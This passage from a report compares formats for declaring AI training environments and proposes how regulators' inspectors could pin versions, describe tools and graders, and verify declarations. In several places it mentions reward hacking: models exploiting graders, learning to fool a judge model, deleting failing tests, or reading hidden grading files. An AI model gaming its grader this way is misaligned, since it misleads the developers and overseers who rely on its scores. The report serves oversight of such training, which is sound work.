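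Two of the formats call a grader a "rubric", another makes it a `verify` endpoint, and a fourth makes it a field in each tool's output, so an inspector couldn't find every grader by searching for one word. Some formats package tasks with the environment. Others leave them to the developer, so two developers could train on the same version of an environment with entirely different tasks.

### Verifiers and the Environments Hub

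Verifiers is a Python library from Prime Intellect, the company that trained INTELLECT-3. In its documentation, Prime Intellect defines an environment as a dataset of prompts, a harness, and a rubric, which is a set of scoring functions. In the earlier example of a library with failing tests, an inspector who installed the environment's package could read the code that loads the prompt, the tools the model had, and the function that turns test results into a score. The package may not contain the prompts, because it can download its dataset when it starts.

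The older version of Verifiers also gives a quick hint of how agentic an environment is. Authors build each environment on a class, a template for code, and the choice of class indicates what kind of interaction to expect:

- `SingleTurnEnv`: the model gives one answer to one prompt.
- `MultiTurnEnv`: the model and the environment take turns until a stopping condition or turn limit.
- `ToolEnv`: the model calls Python functions that remember nothing between calls. `MCPEnv` does the same with tool servers.
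- `StatefulToolEnv`: the tools act on something that lasts for the whole rollout, such as a database connection.
- `SandboxEnv`: the model has a shell in an isolated container. `PythonEnv` adds a running Python session.

An inspector with 500 packages to review could start with those built on `SandboxEnv` and leave the `SingleTurnEnv` packages until last. The class is weak evidence about the packages in between, because a `MultiTurnEnv` could be a word game or a simulated company, and the accountant's spreadsheet would be a `StatefulToolEnv` with or without its hidden web browser.

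The hint from class names may not last, because Prime Intellect has deprecated the older design and plans to remove it. The new version separates the taskset, which contains the tasks, rewards and any task-specific tools, from the harness, such as Codex or Claude Code. One taskset can therefore train a model in a minimal harness or in a full coding agent with its own shell and file tools, and a declaration that named only the taskset would not distinguish between the two. The training configuration can name both the taskset and the harness, and has a setting for whether the harness runs directly on the computer or in a container, so an inspector may learn more from it than from the old class names.

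Authors share these packages through the Environments Hub. Prime Intellect opened the hub in August 2025 because startups were building environments to sell exclusively to a few large AI labs, according to its *Environments Hub* (2025). By February 2026, more than 250 people and organisations had created over 1,000 environments, according to the company's *Introducing Lab* (2026).

To release a new version, an author changes the version number in the file `pyproject.toml` and uploads the package. Earlier versions stay available, so an inspector could install version 1.2 of a spreadsheet environment after the developer had moved on to 1.4. The versions of the other software that the package needs are fixed only if the package's author specifies them exactly. Prime Intellect tells authors to state a minimum version of Verifiers, which allows any later one. Prime Intellect's *Create & Upload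 Environment* gives an example package that depends on tau2-bench, a benchmark stored in a git repository, without specifying a commit (a saved state of the code). A developer who trained in March and an inspector who installed the same version of the environment in September could therefore have different code.

A saved training configuration might not settle the matter. The sample in *Introducing Lab* identifies its environment as `primeintellect/alphabet-sort`, with no version number.

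### OpenEnv

Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv in October 2025. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) includes an early specification and a call for comments. Each environment runs as a server, usually in a container, and the trainer calls `reset`, `step` and `state` over a network. Environments can also offer their tools through MCP. An inspector could operate such an environment without installing it, and request its tool list if it supports MCP.

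Each package has a manifest called `openenv.yaml`. The example in OpenEnv's *Concepts* lists a name, a version, a description, the names of the action and observation classes, and the container image to run, `my-env:latest`. An author can move the `latest` label to a new image at any time, so the environment could change while the manifest stayed the same.

Some published manifests contain much less. kdemon1011's *visual_memory / openenv.yaml* and NeerajCodz's *scrapeRL / openenv.yaml* have no version field, only a `spec_version` of 1, which refers to the manifest format. The scrapeRL file is 91 bytes long and contains only the name and the details needed to start the server. An inspector might guess from the name that a model learns to collect data from websites, but would find no tools, tasks or grader. Hugging Face keeps a history of every uploaded file, so a declaration could still identify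 the exact code by its commit.

A third author wrote a far more informative manifest. In an environment for cleaning up messy spreadsheets, *openenv.yaml* describes three tasks, with limits of 40, 80 and 150 steps, and explains how the grader scores each one. It also breaks down the reward, including penalties of 0.15 for deleting a valid row that merely looks unusual and 0.20 for the model declaring itself finished with a score below 0.6. An inspector could learn quite precisely what the developer rewarded, if the description is true. But the author notes in the file that OpenEnv's software doesn't read the task and reward fields, so changing the grader without updating the manifest wouldn't cause an error.

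OpenEnv leaves the choice of tasks to developers. OpenEnv's *The Task API* describes an optional set of functions that list an environment's tasks, so a training program can, for example, find that an environment holds 7,595 problems and retrieve the twelfth. An inspector could use the same functions in any environment whose author had implemented them.

A committee has coordinated OpenEnv since June 2026. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) names nine founding members, including Meta's PyTorch team, Prime Intellect and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and OpenEnv has since added Microsoft and RadixArk. A regulator that wanted OpenEnv to require a version field could therefore ask the committee. Two of the committee's members also maintain their own formats.

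Plans in the same announcement may make OpenEnv less useful for declarations. The announcement describes OpenEnv as "a protocol layer, not a reward framework" and outlines plans to let developers define rewards in any library they prefer. The current documentation puts the reward inside the environment. If rewards move out, an inspector could receive a complete, working OpenEnv package and still not know what the developer rewarded. The project also calls OpenEnv experimental and warns that its interfaces may change.

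### NeMo Gym

NVIDIA's NeMo Gym has the most detailed manifest of these formats. This invented and shortened example for the accountant's spreadsheet uses fields from NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.environment.manifest*:

```yaml
name: ledger
version: 1.2.0
description: Close a month's accounts in a simulated spreadsheet
kind: environment
integration_profile: custom-gym-agent-loop
resources_server: ledger
agent_server: ledger_agent
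sandbox: docker
session_model: episode
determinism: seeded
reward:
  range: [0.0, 1.0]
  higher_is_better: true
datasets:
  - name: month_end
    type: train
    jsonl_fpath: data/month_end.jsonl
```

The reward range helps an inspector interpret rollouts. A score of 1 is a complete success in this environment, but would be a poor result if scores ran from 0 to 100. The `sandbox` field names the isolated system the environment uses, `session_model` is either `episode` or `step`, and `rollout_driver` gives the location of a Python function that runs the attempts. All three fields are optional, although some integration profiles require extra fields.

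Two of the four integration profiles, `external-agent-loop` and `external-rollout-driver`, are for environments in which outside code runs the interaction. An inspector who sees either one should ask for that code, because it may give the model tools or instructions that don't appear in the environment's own files.

The format also has a `determinism` field, which can be `seeded`, `stochastic` or `unknown`. It sensibly defaults to `unknown`, so an author who doesn't set it hasn't promised that a replay will match.

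NVIDIA describes the manifest as a mix of author-written details and a read-only copy of the settings NeMo Gym determines automatically. The copied settings should be less likely to become outdated than the hand-written reward notes in the data-cleaning example. But the manifest has no field for tools, step limits or a content hash. It identifies the tasks by a file path, so an author could replace all of them without changing the entry. It also gives a reward range but not the criteria for earning the reward.

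NVIDIA's public catalogue, *Browse Environments*, lists each environment's type of grader, which may be a set of rules, a program that runs the model's code, or another language model acting as a judge. The entry for an office assistant lists 27 tools, five databases, 690 tasks and a rule-based grader. An inspector could use the catalogue to find every environment with a language-model judge, because models trained in those environments can learn to write answers that the judge overrates.

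### The Open Reward Standard and Harbor

The Open Reward Standard comes from the company General Reasoning, which also runs the hosting platform OpenReward. It resembles MCP, but according to OpenReward, each tool result can include a reward and a flag that ends the episode. If a model wrote the wrong total in cell B7, the server could report that the write succeeded and return a reward of zero.

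These servers must also list their tools and tasks on request and identify which tasks are for training and which are for testing. An inspector could start a task, try different actions and watch the score, which would reveal a good deal about the grader. But the grader's code stays on the server, so even a patient inspector might miss a reward for something nobody thought to try.

OpenReward's weak point is versioning. Developers keep the code in their own GitHub repositories, as AI Engineer's *General Reasoning* explains, and OpenReward rebuilds the environment each time they update the connected branch. Users reach it by the owner's name and the environment's name, with no version number, so if a developer corrects a grader, the same name then refers to a changed environment. A declaration could cite a commit, since the repository's history should contain the earlier code as long as the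 owner keeps the repository and doesn't rewrite its history.

Harbor pins versions much more strictly. It grew out of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and its basic unit is a single task. Harbor's *Datasets* defines a task as an instruction, a sandbox and a test script, and a dataset as a collection of tasks. According to *Publishing a dataset*, the dataset's manifest records each task's name and a SHA-256 digest of the task's files. Gymnasium's EnvSpec has no equivalent digest.

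The hash covers the prompt and the grader, which OpenEnv may leave out. It doesn't cover software that the sandbox downloads during its build, or the harness, the agent program that Harbor users choose when they run the task. The same task could train a model that has only a shell or one inside Claude Code. Harbor also allows readable labels such as `v1.0` and always attaches `latest` to a new publication, so a declaration should cite the hash instead of a label.

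The self-service registry dates from March 2026 (Harbor (2026)). Datasets published there are private by default, visible only to members of the publishing organisation. OpenReward and the Environments Hub also have private settings. A company could therefore use any of these formats for its in-house environments and give an inspector the same files it would otherwise publish.

### CUBE

In *CUBE*, Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026), led from the software company ServiceNow with collaborators at IBM and several universities, proposed a standard that combines MCP and Gym. They wanted to reduce what they call the "integration tax", the work of connecting each benchmark to each platform. They counted more than 300 agent benchmarks in March 2026 and expected twice as many by the end of the year. Connecting five platforms to 300 benchmarks separately would take 1,500 connectors. With a shared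 standard, each platform and each benchmark would need only one, for a total of 305.

CUBE has four layers:

1. The task layer uses MCP's `tools/list` and `tools/call` for actions, and adds the functions that MCP lacks. `cube/reset` restores the task to its starting state, and `cube/evaluate` returns the same five values as Gymnasium's `step`.
2. The benchmark layer lists the available tasks, starts them, and manages anything they share. WebArena, for example, is a set of simulated websites that serves many tasks.
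3. The package layer covers installation, the computing resources that a benchmark needs, and test tasks with known solutions.
4. The registry layer is a public catalogue.

Each registry entry has an identifier, name, version, authors, related paper, package name, task licence, copyright notice, compliance badges, runtime, hardware requirements and number of tasks. Lacoste and colleagues chose these fields to help researchers find benchmarks they can run. The `runtime` field would interest an inspector most, because one of its six values, `live`, indicates live internet access. The field could have revealed the browser in the accountant's spreadsheet. But an entry can have only one runtime, and an author could accurately enter `docker` for a container that also had internet access.

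The registry has no fields for tools, graders or content hashes, and it stores no code, but points to PyPI, the public site for Python packages. An inspector would learn more from the running environment. `tools/list` gives the tools, and an optional function, `cube/privileged_info`, can return the grader's source code or the correct answers. The designers added this function to let automated judges work out why an agent had failed, but it would suit an inspector equally well.

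CUBE's `tool_config` setting lets users replace a benchmark's tools without changing its code, which is useful for comparing, for example, two ways of controlling a browser. However, a model could then get a narrow set of tools in one training run and a broad set in another under the same benchmark name and version. A CUBE entry in a declaration would therefore need to include this setting.

Lacoste and colleagues compare CUBE with four other projects. They regard NeMo Gym as complementary because it mainly concerns running rollouts at scale. OpenEnv leaves users to set up any services that several tasks share. Harbor gives each task its own container, so its catalogue at the time left out WebArena and the desktop benchmark OSWorld. CUBE can package both kinds of benchmark. This matters for declarations because an inspector could not run a WebArena task without its websites.

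The fourth project, AgentBeats, from a group at Berkeley, turns each benchmark into a "judge agent" that sends work to the agent under test and scores the result. It uses MCP for tools and a second protocol, A2A, for messages between agents. Its catalogue covered more than 250 benchmarks in 17 domains. AgentBeats is mainly for evaluation, but it has a bridge to Gym-style training, so its benchmarks could appear in a declaration.

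This comparison comes from CUBE's designers, and parts of it are out of date. It lists more than 40 environments for NeMo Gym, but NVIDIA listed over 100 by August. CUBE had nine packages in March.

### The formats side by side

The table leaves out AgentBeats because AgentBeats focuses on evaluation. The fifth column describes what an inspector could find without reading source code.

| Format | Unit registered | Where the code lives | How versions are fixed | Tools, graders and tasks | Catalogue size |
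|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | Python package or taskset | Environments Hub | Author's version number, with earlier versions kept | No separate list required | 1,000+ (February 2026) |
| OpenEnv | Server with a manifest | Usually Hugging Face | Version field, sometimes missing | Tools through MCP; tasks if the author adds the Task API; graders not listed | 4,000+ MCP-compatible environments on Hugging Face (May 2026) |
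| NeMo Gym | Environment with a manifest | GitHub, with datasets on Hugging Face | Required version field | Grader type in the catalogue; file paths for tasks; tools not listed consistently | 100+ (August 2026) |
| Open Reward Standard | Environment on a server | Developers' own GitHub repositories | Repository history only | Tools and tasks on request; graders not listed | 330+ (May 2026) |
| Harbor | Task, grouped into datasets | Harbor's registry or a git repository | Content hash, revision number and labels | Tasks listed, each with its test script; tools depend on the harness | 46+ adapted benchmarks (March 2026) |
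| CUBE | Benchmark | PyPI | Author's version number | Tools and tasks on request; graders if the author shares them | 9 (March 2026) |

The catalogue sizes aren't comparable, even apart from their dates. In OpenEnv's *Environments*, one entry, Agent World Model, contains 1,000 simulated environments with 10,000 tasks in total, and another, RLVE Gym, contains 400 environments. One of NVIDIA's two descriptions of its own catalogue equates each environment with a resources server, the component that holds the tools and grader, while the other excludes resources servers that are only reusable parts. Verifiers' older design can also merge several environments into a group that a trainer treats as one.

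### One environment under several names

Developers have written adapters between most of these formats. Verifiers can load environments from OpenEnv, Harbor and Gymnasium. Reasoning Gym, a library that generates puzzles, has adapters in Verifiers, OpenEnv and NeMo Gym. NVIDIA's catalogue has an environment named `openenv`, which runs Python code through OpenEnv. An inspector who saw that name in a declaration might mistake it for the OpenEnv format itself.

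The adapters can also form chains. A model could train on the same Terminal-Bench task in Harbor, in OpenEnv's wrapper for the benchmark, or in Verifiers through an adapter for Harbor or OpenEnv, and a declaration might give a different name in each case.

Content hashes would not reliably reveal these duplicates. OpenEnv's *CLI* describes an `import` command that copies an Open Reward Standard or Verifiers environment into a new OpenEnv package, under whatever name the user chooses. Because the command adds files and leaves out compiled programs and files that probably contain passwords, the copy has a different hash from the original, even if the two behave identically. Rewritten environments are even harder to match. HuggingEnvs, a collection of examples, includes a Wordle game, described as "Same logic, six dialects", that was written separately for six formats.

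If a developer listed all six versions of Wordle, an inspector might mistake one word game for six kinds of training and overestimate how general the model was. Duplicates also make it harder to share findings. If one inspector discovered that a popular coding environment rewards models for deleting the tests they fail, others would want to check every declaration that includes it, but it may appear in some under another name.

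An inspector also cannot assume that two versions of an environment with a common origin train the same behaviour. Kolavi and colleagues point out that the Open Reward Standard can score every tool call, whereas NeMo Gym scores the attempt at the end. A developer who moved the spreadsheet environment from the Open Reward Standard to NeMo Gym might stop rewarding each correct cell and reward only a correct balance sheet. An adapter could also add tools or shorten the time limit.

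NeMo Gym has the best partial remedy, an optional manifest field called `adopted_from`. It records the repository an environment came from, a reference to a particular point in that repository's history, and the date someone last reconciled the two. If every entry had this field, an inspector could group environments by origin and look for differences within each group. Anyone who wrote an independent version would have to fill it in honestly, because there might be no shared code to reveal the origin.

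### One required format or a common set of fields

A regulator could require every developer to submit environments in a single format. One inspection program could then handle every environment, and missing information would be easy to spot. Lacoste and colleagues argue against relying on converters between formats, which they say only move the integration work elsewhere and add new ways to fail. They advocate a voluntary standard among researchers and explicitly say they don't want a mandate, but their argument also applies to an inspector who has to maintain six sets of tools.

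The work of converting environments is probably a weaker objection than it seems. Kolavi and colleagues had Claude write the Wordle environment for all six formats in a single session, and the three simplest versions took minutes. A simulated company would take longer, since Wordle needs no websites, databases or virtual machines, but a lab with the money to train a frontier agent could also afford the conversion.

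A more serious problem is that the model didn't train in the converted environment. Suppose a developer's in-house simulation allows 500 steps and the converted copy stops after 50, or the conversion drops a tool. An inspector who examined only the copy would accurately describe an environment the model never trained in. To catch the difference, the inspector would need the original code, so requiring the format would have saved very little work.

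The regulator could avoid this by making developers train in the required format as well, but that would dictate a large part of their training software. Kolavi and colleagues divide formats into those that run environments as separate servers and those that run them inside the training program. Servers keep untrusted code apart from the trainer. Running inside the program avoids network delays and takes under a millisecond to start, which suits short puzzles. For shells and browsers the choice affects speed less, because starting the sandbox and running the tools take up most of the time. So a rule that favoured servers would mainly burden simple environments, which worry an inspector least.

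The formats are also too new to write into law. All six in the Hugging Face comparison appeared in 2025. The comparison predicts that the field will settle on fewer protocols within a year and names MCP and the Open Reward Standard as likely to remain. A rule that required developers to state each environment's Verifiers class would depend on a design that Prime Intellect is about to remove.

The alternative is to accept any format that supplies certain facts. Together, the formats already provide most of these facts, but no single format has them all. Harbor has content hashes, NeMo Gym records origins and reward ranges, the Open Reward Standard lists tasks and tools, and CUBE has a field that can indicate live internet access. A developer using Harbor would have to add the harness and its tools, and one using OpenReward would have to add a commit and the grader's code.

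One drawback of this approach is that the regulator would have to define each field, because "version", "task" and "environment" mean different things in different formats. Reasoning Gym, for example, contains over 100 types of puzzle and can generate unlimited problems from them, so its number of tasks could be counted as one, over 100 or unlimited. Hand-written fields can also stop matching the code, as they could in the data-cleaning manifest. Where a format can output a list of its tools and tasks, the regulator should prefer that list to a developer's summary.

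Common fields seem the better choice while the formats are changing this quickly, provided that developers also hand over the original code. The regulator could still prescribe one layout for the entry, since an entry is a short text file and converting it doesn't alter the environment it describes. Inspectors could use existing adapters to run environments from different formats in one program, and run the developer's own version whenever an adapter might have changed the result.

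## Writing an entry, fixing its version and testing it

INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter language model that Prime Intellect released in late 2025, is a good test case for a common set of fields because the company has published all of the model's reinforcement learning environments on the Environments Hub. Prime Intellect wrote its technical report for other researchers, and no regulator had asked it for a declaration.

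### The training environments of INTELLECT-3

The table below rearranges the environment descriptions in *INTELLECT-3* as a declaration. All hub names begin with `primeintellect/`. "Not stated" means the environment's description omits the detail.

| Hub name | Tasks | Tools | Turn limit | Grader | Network access | Several steps with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i3-math` | 21,200 | None mentioned | Not stated | A rule-based check, then a judge model for answers marked wrong | Not stated | No |
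| `i3-code` | 8,600 | None mentioned | 1 | Up to 15 test cases per problem | Not stated | No |
| `i3-science` | 29,300 | None mentioned | Not stated | A rule-based check and a judge model | Not stated | No |
| `i3-logic` | 11,600 | None mentioned | Not stated | Checking programs for 29 kinds of puzzle | Not stated | Probably not |
| `deepdive` | 2,200 | `search`, `click`, `open`, `finish` | Not stated | 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | Live web | Yes |
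| `deepswe` | Not stated | Shell commands, file editing, `submit` | 200 | The project's own tests | Not stated | Yes |
| `mini-swe-agent-plus` | Not stated | Shell commands, file editing | 200 | The project's own tests | Not stated | Yes |

An inspector would start with the last three rows. In `deepdive`, the model researches a question on the web and submits its answer through `finish`. In the two software engineering environments, it explores a copy of a GitHub project and tries to fix a reported problem. The inspector would need to ask a follow-up question about the logic environment, because its puzzles include Minesweeper, which a person plays over many moves but a developer could present as a single prompt.

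Class names in Verifiers can be misleading. The code environment inherits from `SandboxEnv`, which usually gives a model a shell, but here the sandbox only runs tests on the model's single answer.

Task counts can also mislead. Counting only the first five rows would make INTELLECT-3 look like a model trained almost entirely to answer exam questions, because web research makes up only 3 per cent of their 72,900 tasks. Prime Intellect also hosts more than 20,000 container images with GitHub projects installed, and if each served one software engineering task, tasks with tools would make up about 24 per cent of the total. Even that figure would be a poor measure of the training, because the company adjusted the mix of data and one 200-turn attempt can contain far more model output than one maths answer. The number and length of rollouts from each environment would be more informative.

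The table is also an incomplete declaration. Before reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect fine-tuned the model on examples that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had generated in other environments on the hub. Those environments would need entries too.

### NVIDIA's releases for Nemotron 3

NVIDIA (2025) announced Nemotron 3 as a family of three open models, Nano, Super and Ultra, and promised to release all the training data it had the right to redistribute. The public releases may therefore omit data that an inspector would need to see.

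For Nano, NVIDIA links two science environments to their datasets and source code. The code links point to the repository's main branch, so they show the current code rather than the version used in training.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* divides reinforcement learning into six stages, each with its own file of tasks: three stages with automatically checked rewards, two of software engineering, and one based on human feedback. INTELLECT-3's environment list doesn't include a comparable training order. NVIDIA's 2025 announcement described training Nemotron 3 models on all their tasks simultaneously, so a declaration copied from it would have been wrong about Super.

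The Super guide fixes some software versions much more firmly than others. It specifies an exact commit for the sandbox that runs the model's code, but labels the resulting image `latest`, which can later point to a different image. It identifies the training container by a version tag, and downloads the training code and task files without specifying a commit.

NVIDIA released its 550-billion-parameter model Ultra in June 2026. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes a stage in which the model learned from several teacher models. NVIDIA's release notes for NeMo Gym say the company published the environments and datasets used in training. But a guide also titled *Nemotron 3 Ultra* warns that its recipe is "not a full replication of the Ultra RL pipeline". The full pipeline used a changing panel of teachers that specialised in areas such as search, office work and software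 engineering. If those teachers learned their skills in separate environments, a regulator would have to decide whether Ultra's declaration should include those environments.

NVIDIA counts more than 70 new environments, including benchmarks, in the NeMo Gym release notes, but its launch announcement gives 15 new reinforcement learning environments and 55 in total.

### Fixing what an entry refers to

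An inspector who reads `primeintellect/deepdive` in a declaration needs to obtain the same software that the developer used. A name is not enough, and neither is a version number on its own. The entry has to fix seven things:

1. Package version. By default, the hub's install command fetches the newest version. According to Prime Intellect's *Install & Use Environment*, a user can request an older one by adding its number, as in `will/wordle@0.1.3`. INTELLECT-3's environment list gives hub names without version numbers.
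2. Content hash. Prime Intellect's *Overview* explains that the hub distributes environments as wheels, the standard archive files for Python packages. A developer can compute a hash of the wheel, and an inspector can check that their copy has the same one.
3. Dependencies. A lock file records the exact version of every other package that the environment installs, including packages that its dependencies need.
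4. Container image. The entry should give an image digest, which is a hash of the image's contents, instead of a tag such as `v0.7.0`. For an environment with 20,000 images, the developer could list every digest in a separate file and put the hash of that file in the entry.
5. Task-set revision. Developers often store tasks outside the package, so the entry should give the commit of the repository that holds them.
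6. Grader. The package hash covers the scoring code, but not a judge model that the code calls. The entry also needs the judge's name, revision, prompt and settings.
7. Configuration. This includes the harness and any options that the developer chose when starting the environment.

The task-set revision matters even when the number of tasks stays the same. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3-RL*, the repository for the maths, code, science and logic tasks, had 34 commits by December 2025. One removed an instruction from the code prompts but left the problems unchanged. Another removed science questions with long answers and no reward. The latest, `3c1ecf6`, only added difficulty scores to the maths tasks.

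A hash would change in all three cases. An inspector can use it to confirm that two copies are identical, but not to judge whether a difference between them is important, so developers should keep a short record of changes alongside the hashes.

Configuration can alter an environment as much as new code can. In an example from Prime Intellect's documentation, a training file loads a maths environment with `max_turns = 10`. Changing that number to 200 would allow much longer attempts with the same package. `deepdive` has an optional penalty for repeated search queries, which INTELLECT-3's developers set to zero. Another developer could turn the penalty on and train a model to search differently without changing the package hash.

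A loosely written entry would quickly become ambiguous, as later changes to the same environments show. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes a new version of DeepDive that contains only questions and scoring. The harness now supplies the search tool, so "DeepDive" could mean an environment with four known tools or a set of questions for an agent with any number of tools.

The catalogue in the same announcement includes 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, a collection of software engineering problems, but the package loads a cleaned version with 6,275 tasks by default. An entry should give the number of tasks the environment loaded.

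### Parts that keep changing

A developer who fixed all seven things still could not make `deepdive` behave exactly as it did in 2025, because its search tool sends queries to Serper, a commercial search service, and its other tools download live pages. A page that contained the answer during training may since have disappeared, or someone may have published an answer that was previously hard to find. Either change would alter the task's difficulty even if every hash matched.

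Developers can avoid this by training on a fixed collection of pages. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers a search service that covers two large public web collections and returns documents in the same order each time. BrowseComp-Plus, one of the task sets in Prime Intellect's July release, uses 100,195 fixed documents and supplies its own search tool. But some developers will have good reasons to train on the live web, and requiring a fixed collection would change their training to suit the inspection. These developers could instead save the queries and returned pages from each rollout, and state the search provider and training dates in the entry.

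A judge model is easier to preserve, provided the developer has its weights. INTELLECT-3's maths environment first checks answers with a rule-based program. This program sometimes rejects correct answers, so the environment passes any rejected answer to CompassVerifier-7B, an openly available model.

Replacing this judge could change what the model learns. Suppose INTELLECT-3 makes 16 attempts at a problem and the program accepts four. Without a judge, the average score is 0.25, and each rejected attempt gets an adjusted score of −0.25 when the trainer subtracts the average. If the judge accepts two more, the average rises to 0.375 and those two attempts each get an adjusted score of +0.625, so the trainer encourages attempts it would otherwise have discouraged. An inspector could keep a copy of CompassVerifier-7B and repeat its decisions, but if the judge were a commercial model available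 only through its provider, the provider might have withdrawn it.

Filtering also makes the tasks used in training differ from those in the package. Prime Intellect had small Qwen models attempt each maths, code, science and logic problem 8 or 16 times, and used the results to remove easy problems at various stages. During reinforcement learning, it stopped using any problem that INTELLECT-3 solved in all 16 attempts. INTELLECT-3 may therefore have trained on fewer than the 21,200 maths tasks in the pool.

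This second filter depends partly on chance. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it 16 times in a row is $0.95^{16}$, or about 44 per cent. Two training runs that start with identical environments could therefore soon draw different tasks. An entry can include the filtering rule, but identifying the tasks that passed it requires a log from the run.

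### A minimal entry

The following entry for `deepdive` is an illustration, not one that Prime Intellect has published. Parentheses mark values for the developer to supply.

```yaml
environment: primeintellect/deepdive
description: Answer difficult questions by searching the live web
package:
  version: (version number)
  sha256: (hash of the wheel)
dependencies: (hash of the lock file)
images: (digests, or none)
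tasks:
  source: DeepDive, questions for reinforcement learning
  revision: (commit)
  count: 2200
  filtering: (rules for removing and drawing tasks)
harness: (name and version, or built into the package)
tools: [search, click, open, finish]
turn_limit: (number)
network:
  access: live
  services: [Serper]
grader:
  reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise
  judge: (model, revision, prompt and settings, or none)
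settings:
  redundancy_penalty: 0
use:
  purpose: reinforcement learning
  dates: (first and last day)
examples: (hash of a file of 20 recorded attempts and their scores)
```

The hashes and revisions identify the software and let an inspector obtain the right files. The description, tools, turn limit, network access and reward describe the software and what a model could learn from it. A developer could fill in every hash correctly and still write a false description, so an inspector has to check the two groups of fields in different ways.

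The `examples` field lets an inspector check whether the grader still works as it did. The developer saves 20 attempts with a range of scores, and the inspector runs the grader on them again. A test-based grader should reproduce every score. A judge model may score a few differently, so the developer should also state how much variation to expect.

The entry leaves out authors, licences and hardware requirements. Researchers need this information when choosing an environment, but it has little to do with what a model learns. An inspector who wants to run the environment can ask for the hardware requirements separately.

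It also needs a rule for when to start a new entry. A sensible rule would put attempts in the same entry if they used the same package, harness, tools and settings. Each of INTELLECT-3's software engineering environments would then be one entry with a long list of tasks, even if it contained thousands of repositories. Giving the model a new tool would always require a new entry, as would changing a setting. If Prime Intellect had raised the turn limit from 100 to 200 halfway through training, it would have written two entries with different dates.

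### Tests that already exist

Environment authors can run several automatic tests, mostly to find mistakes before publishing. Gymnasium's `check_env` function tests the interface by checking that an environment defines its action and observation spaces, that resetting it twice with the same seed gives the same observation, and that `step` returns five values of the right types. The addition quiz and the shell described earlier could both pass this test.

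Given a folder, OpenEnv's `openenv validate` command looks for required files, including the manifest and a lock file, and checks that the environment is set up to run in a container and start as a server. Given the address of a running server, it checks the server's responses against OpenEnv's interface and reports which criteria the server met. The lock file check would be especially useful to an inspector, because it may be impossible to rebuild the software the developer used without a lock file. But the documented checks don't compare the manifest's description with the tools or the grader.

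In *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, OpenEnv contributors zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex also propose testing the quality of environments automatically. They argue that the hub has grown so fast that people struggle to tell which environments are worth using for training, and they want validation to set a clear standard and raise quality across the hub. The `validate` command did not include the proposal as of version 0.4.1, whose documentation lists only checks of files, deployment and the interface. If OpenEnv adopts it, a high rating would be evidence that an environment is useful for improving models, and those are the environments an inspector most needs to know about. However, a developer could still describe a highly rated environment dishonestly.

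CUBE tests whether an environment can be completed. Lacoste and colleagues require each package to include a few sample tasks and a scripted agent guaranteed to solve them. The test program runs a whole attempt and checks that the reward reaches 1.0. It needs no language model, so authors can repeat it cheaply whenever they change the code. Passing shows that the package installs, its tools work on those tasks, and at least one series of actions earns full marks. It doesn't show which other actions earn full marks. The environment's author writes both the tasks and the agent.

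CUBE also has a stress test, which checks that resetting a task repeatedly gives the same result, that simultaneous tasks don't interfere with each other, and that the environment stays within its declared resource limits. The last check does compare the developer's description with the environment's behaviour. It could detect that an environment declared to use 4 gigabytes of memory used 16, but it doesn't cover tools or rewards.

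Prime Intellect's `validate` command tests graders more thoroughly by running each software engineering task twice, once with a known correct fix, which the grader must accept, and once with no changes, which must not receive full marks. These tests found many faults. Prime Intellect's cleaned version of Multi-SWE-RL kept only 2,232 of 4,703 tasks. The company also removed 56 of the 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym, mostly because their tests depended on timing or a network connection.

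Prime Intellect acknowledges that these tests miss some faults in graders. A grader may require a particular error message and reject a fix that works equally well, but the known fix always passes because the original programmer wrote it alongside the tests. A grader may also accept a bad solution that nobody tried, such as editing a test file. The company has seen models learn to exploit graders in its own training runs.

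The accountant's spreadsheet whose entry omits a web browser could pass all of these tests. The interface would work, the server would start, and a scripted agent could close the books and earn a reward of 1.0 without opening the browser. The grader could accept correct accounts and reject unfinished ones. The tests check whether an environment has the right form, works properly and is good enough for training, but not whether its entry describes it honestly, because authors had no reason to build a test for lying about their own work.

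A regulator should still require these tests as a first step. An inspector can't investigate an environment that won't start, and catching faults automatically leaves more time for the harder questions.

### Testing whether the description is true

The most useful additional test is to compare the tools listed in the entry with the tools that a model receives. Verifiers makes this fairly easy, because its environments can connect to any model server that uses OpenAI's standard format. An inspector could connect an environment to a small program that stands in for the model, records each request, including the prompt and tool definitions, and sends back scripted actions. For `deepdive`, the requests should include `search`, `click`, `open` and `finish`, and if they also included `send_email`, the entry would be false.

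The inspector should run this test with the developer's harness and settings, since either can add tools. In Verifiers' newer design, Prime Intellect treats tools defined by the task set as MCP servers that the harness connects to, so the inspector could request the list of those tools directly. The fake model would also record any tools built into the harness. The test should cover many tasks, because an environment can offer different tools for each.

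A matching tool list is much less reassuring when one of the tools is a shell. The description "shell commands and file editing" is accurate for INTELLECT-3's software engineering environments, but it doesn't specify which programs, files or passwords the model could find. Prime Intellect's `debug` command prepares the sandbox for a chosen task and runs any command inside it, so an inspector could list the installed programs, search for credentials and try to contact an outside website.

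They should also look for files that belong to the grader. The original R2E-Gym images keep the grading tests in a folder called `/r2e_tests`, where a model can read them and could learn to write code that satisfies them. Prime Intellect's July version hides those tests until scoring, so the model has to work from the description of the problem. Both versions fit the phrase "fix bugs in software projects", so the entry should specify whether the model can read or change the grading material.

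Network access is harder to check from a copy. Prime Intellect's sandboxes have configurable network rules, which may come from the computers running the training rather than the package. A sandbox that can't reach the internet on an inspector's machine might have been able to during training. The inspector would also need the developer's network settings, and should treat the entry's `access` field as unconfirmed until they have them.

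A simple script is enough to test the turn limit. In the software engineering environments, the fake model could ask for a list of files at every turn and never submit an answer. The environment should stop it after 200 turns. If it doesn't, the real model could have trained on longer runs than the developer declared.

Checking the grader takes more judgement. After rescoring the saved examples, the inspector could prepare pairs of attempts that differ in one respect. For example, two attempts might produce identical accounts, with only one using the browser. A difference in score would suggest that the developer had rewarded browsing without declaring it. The inspector should also read the scoring code, because a reward that depended on an unusual word or file name could easily go undetected in the prepared attempts.

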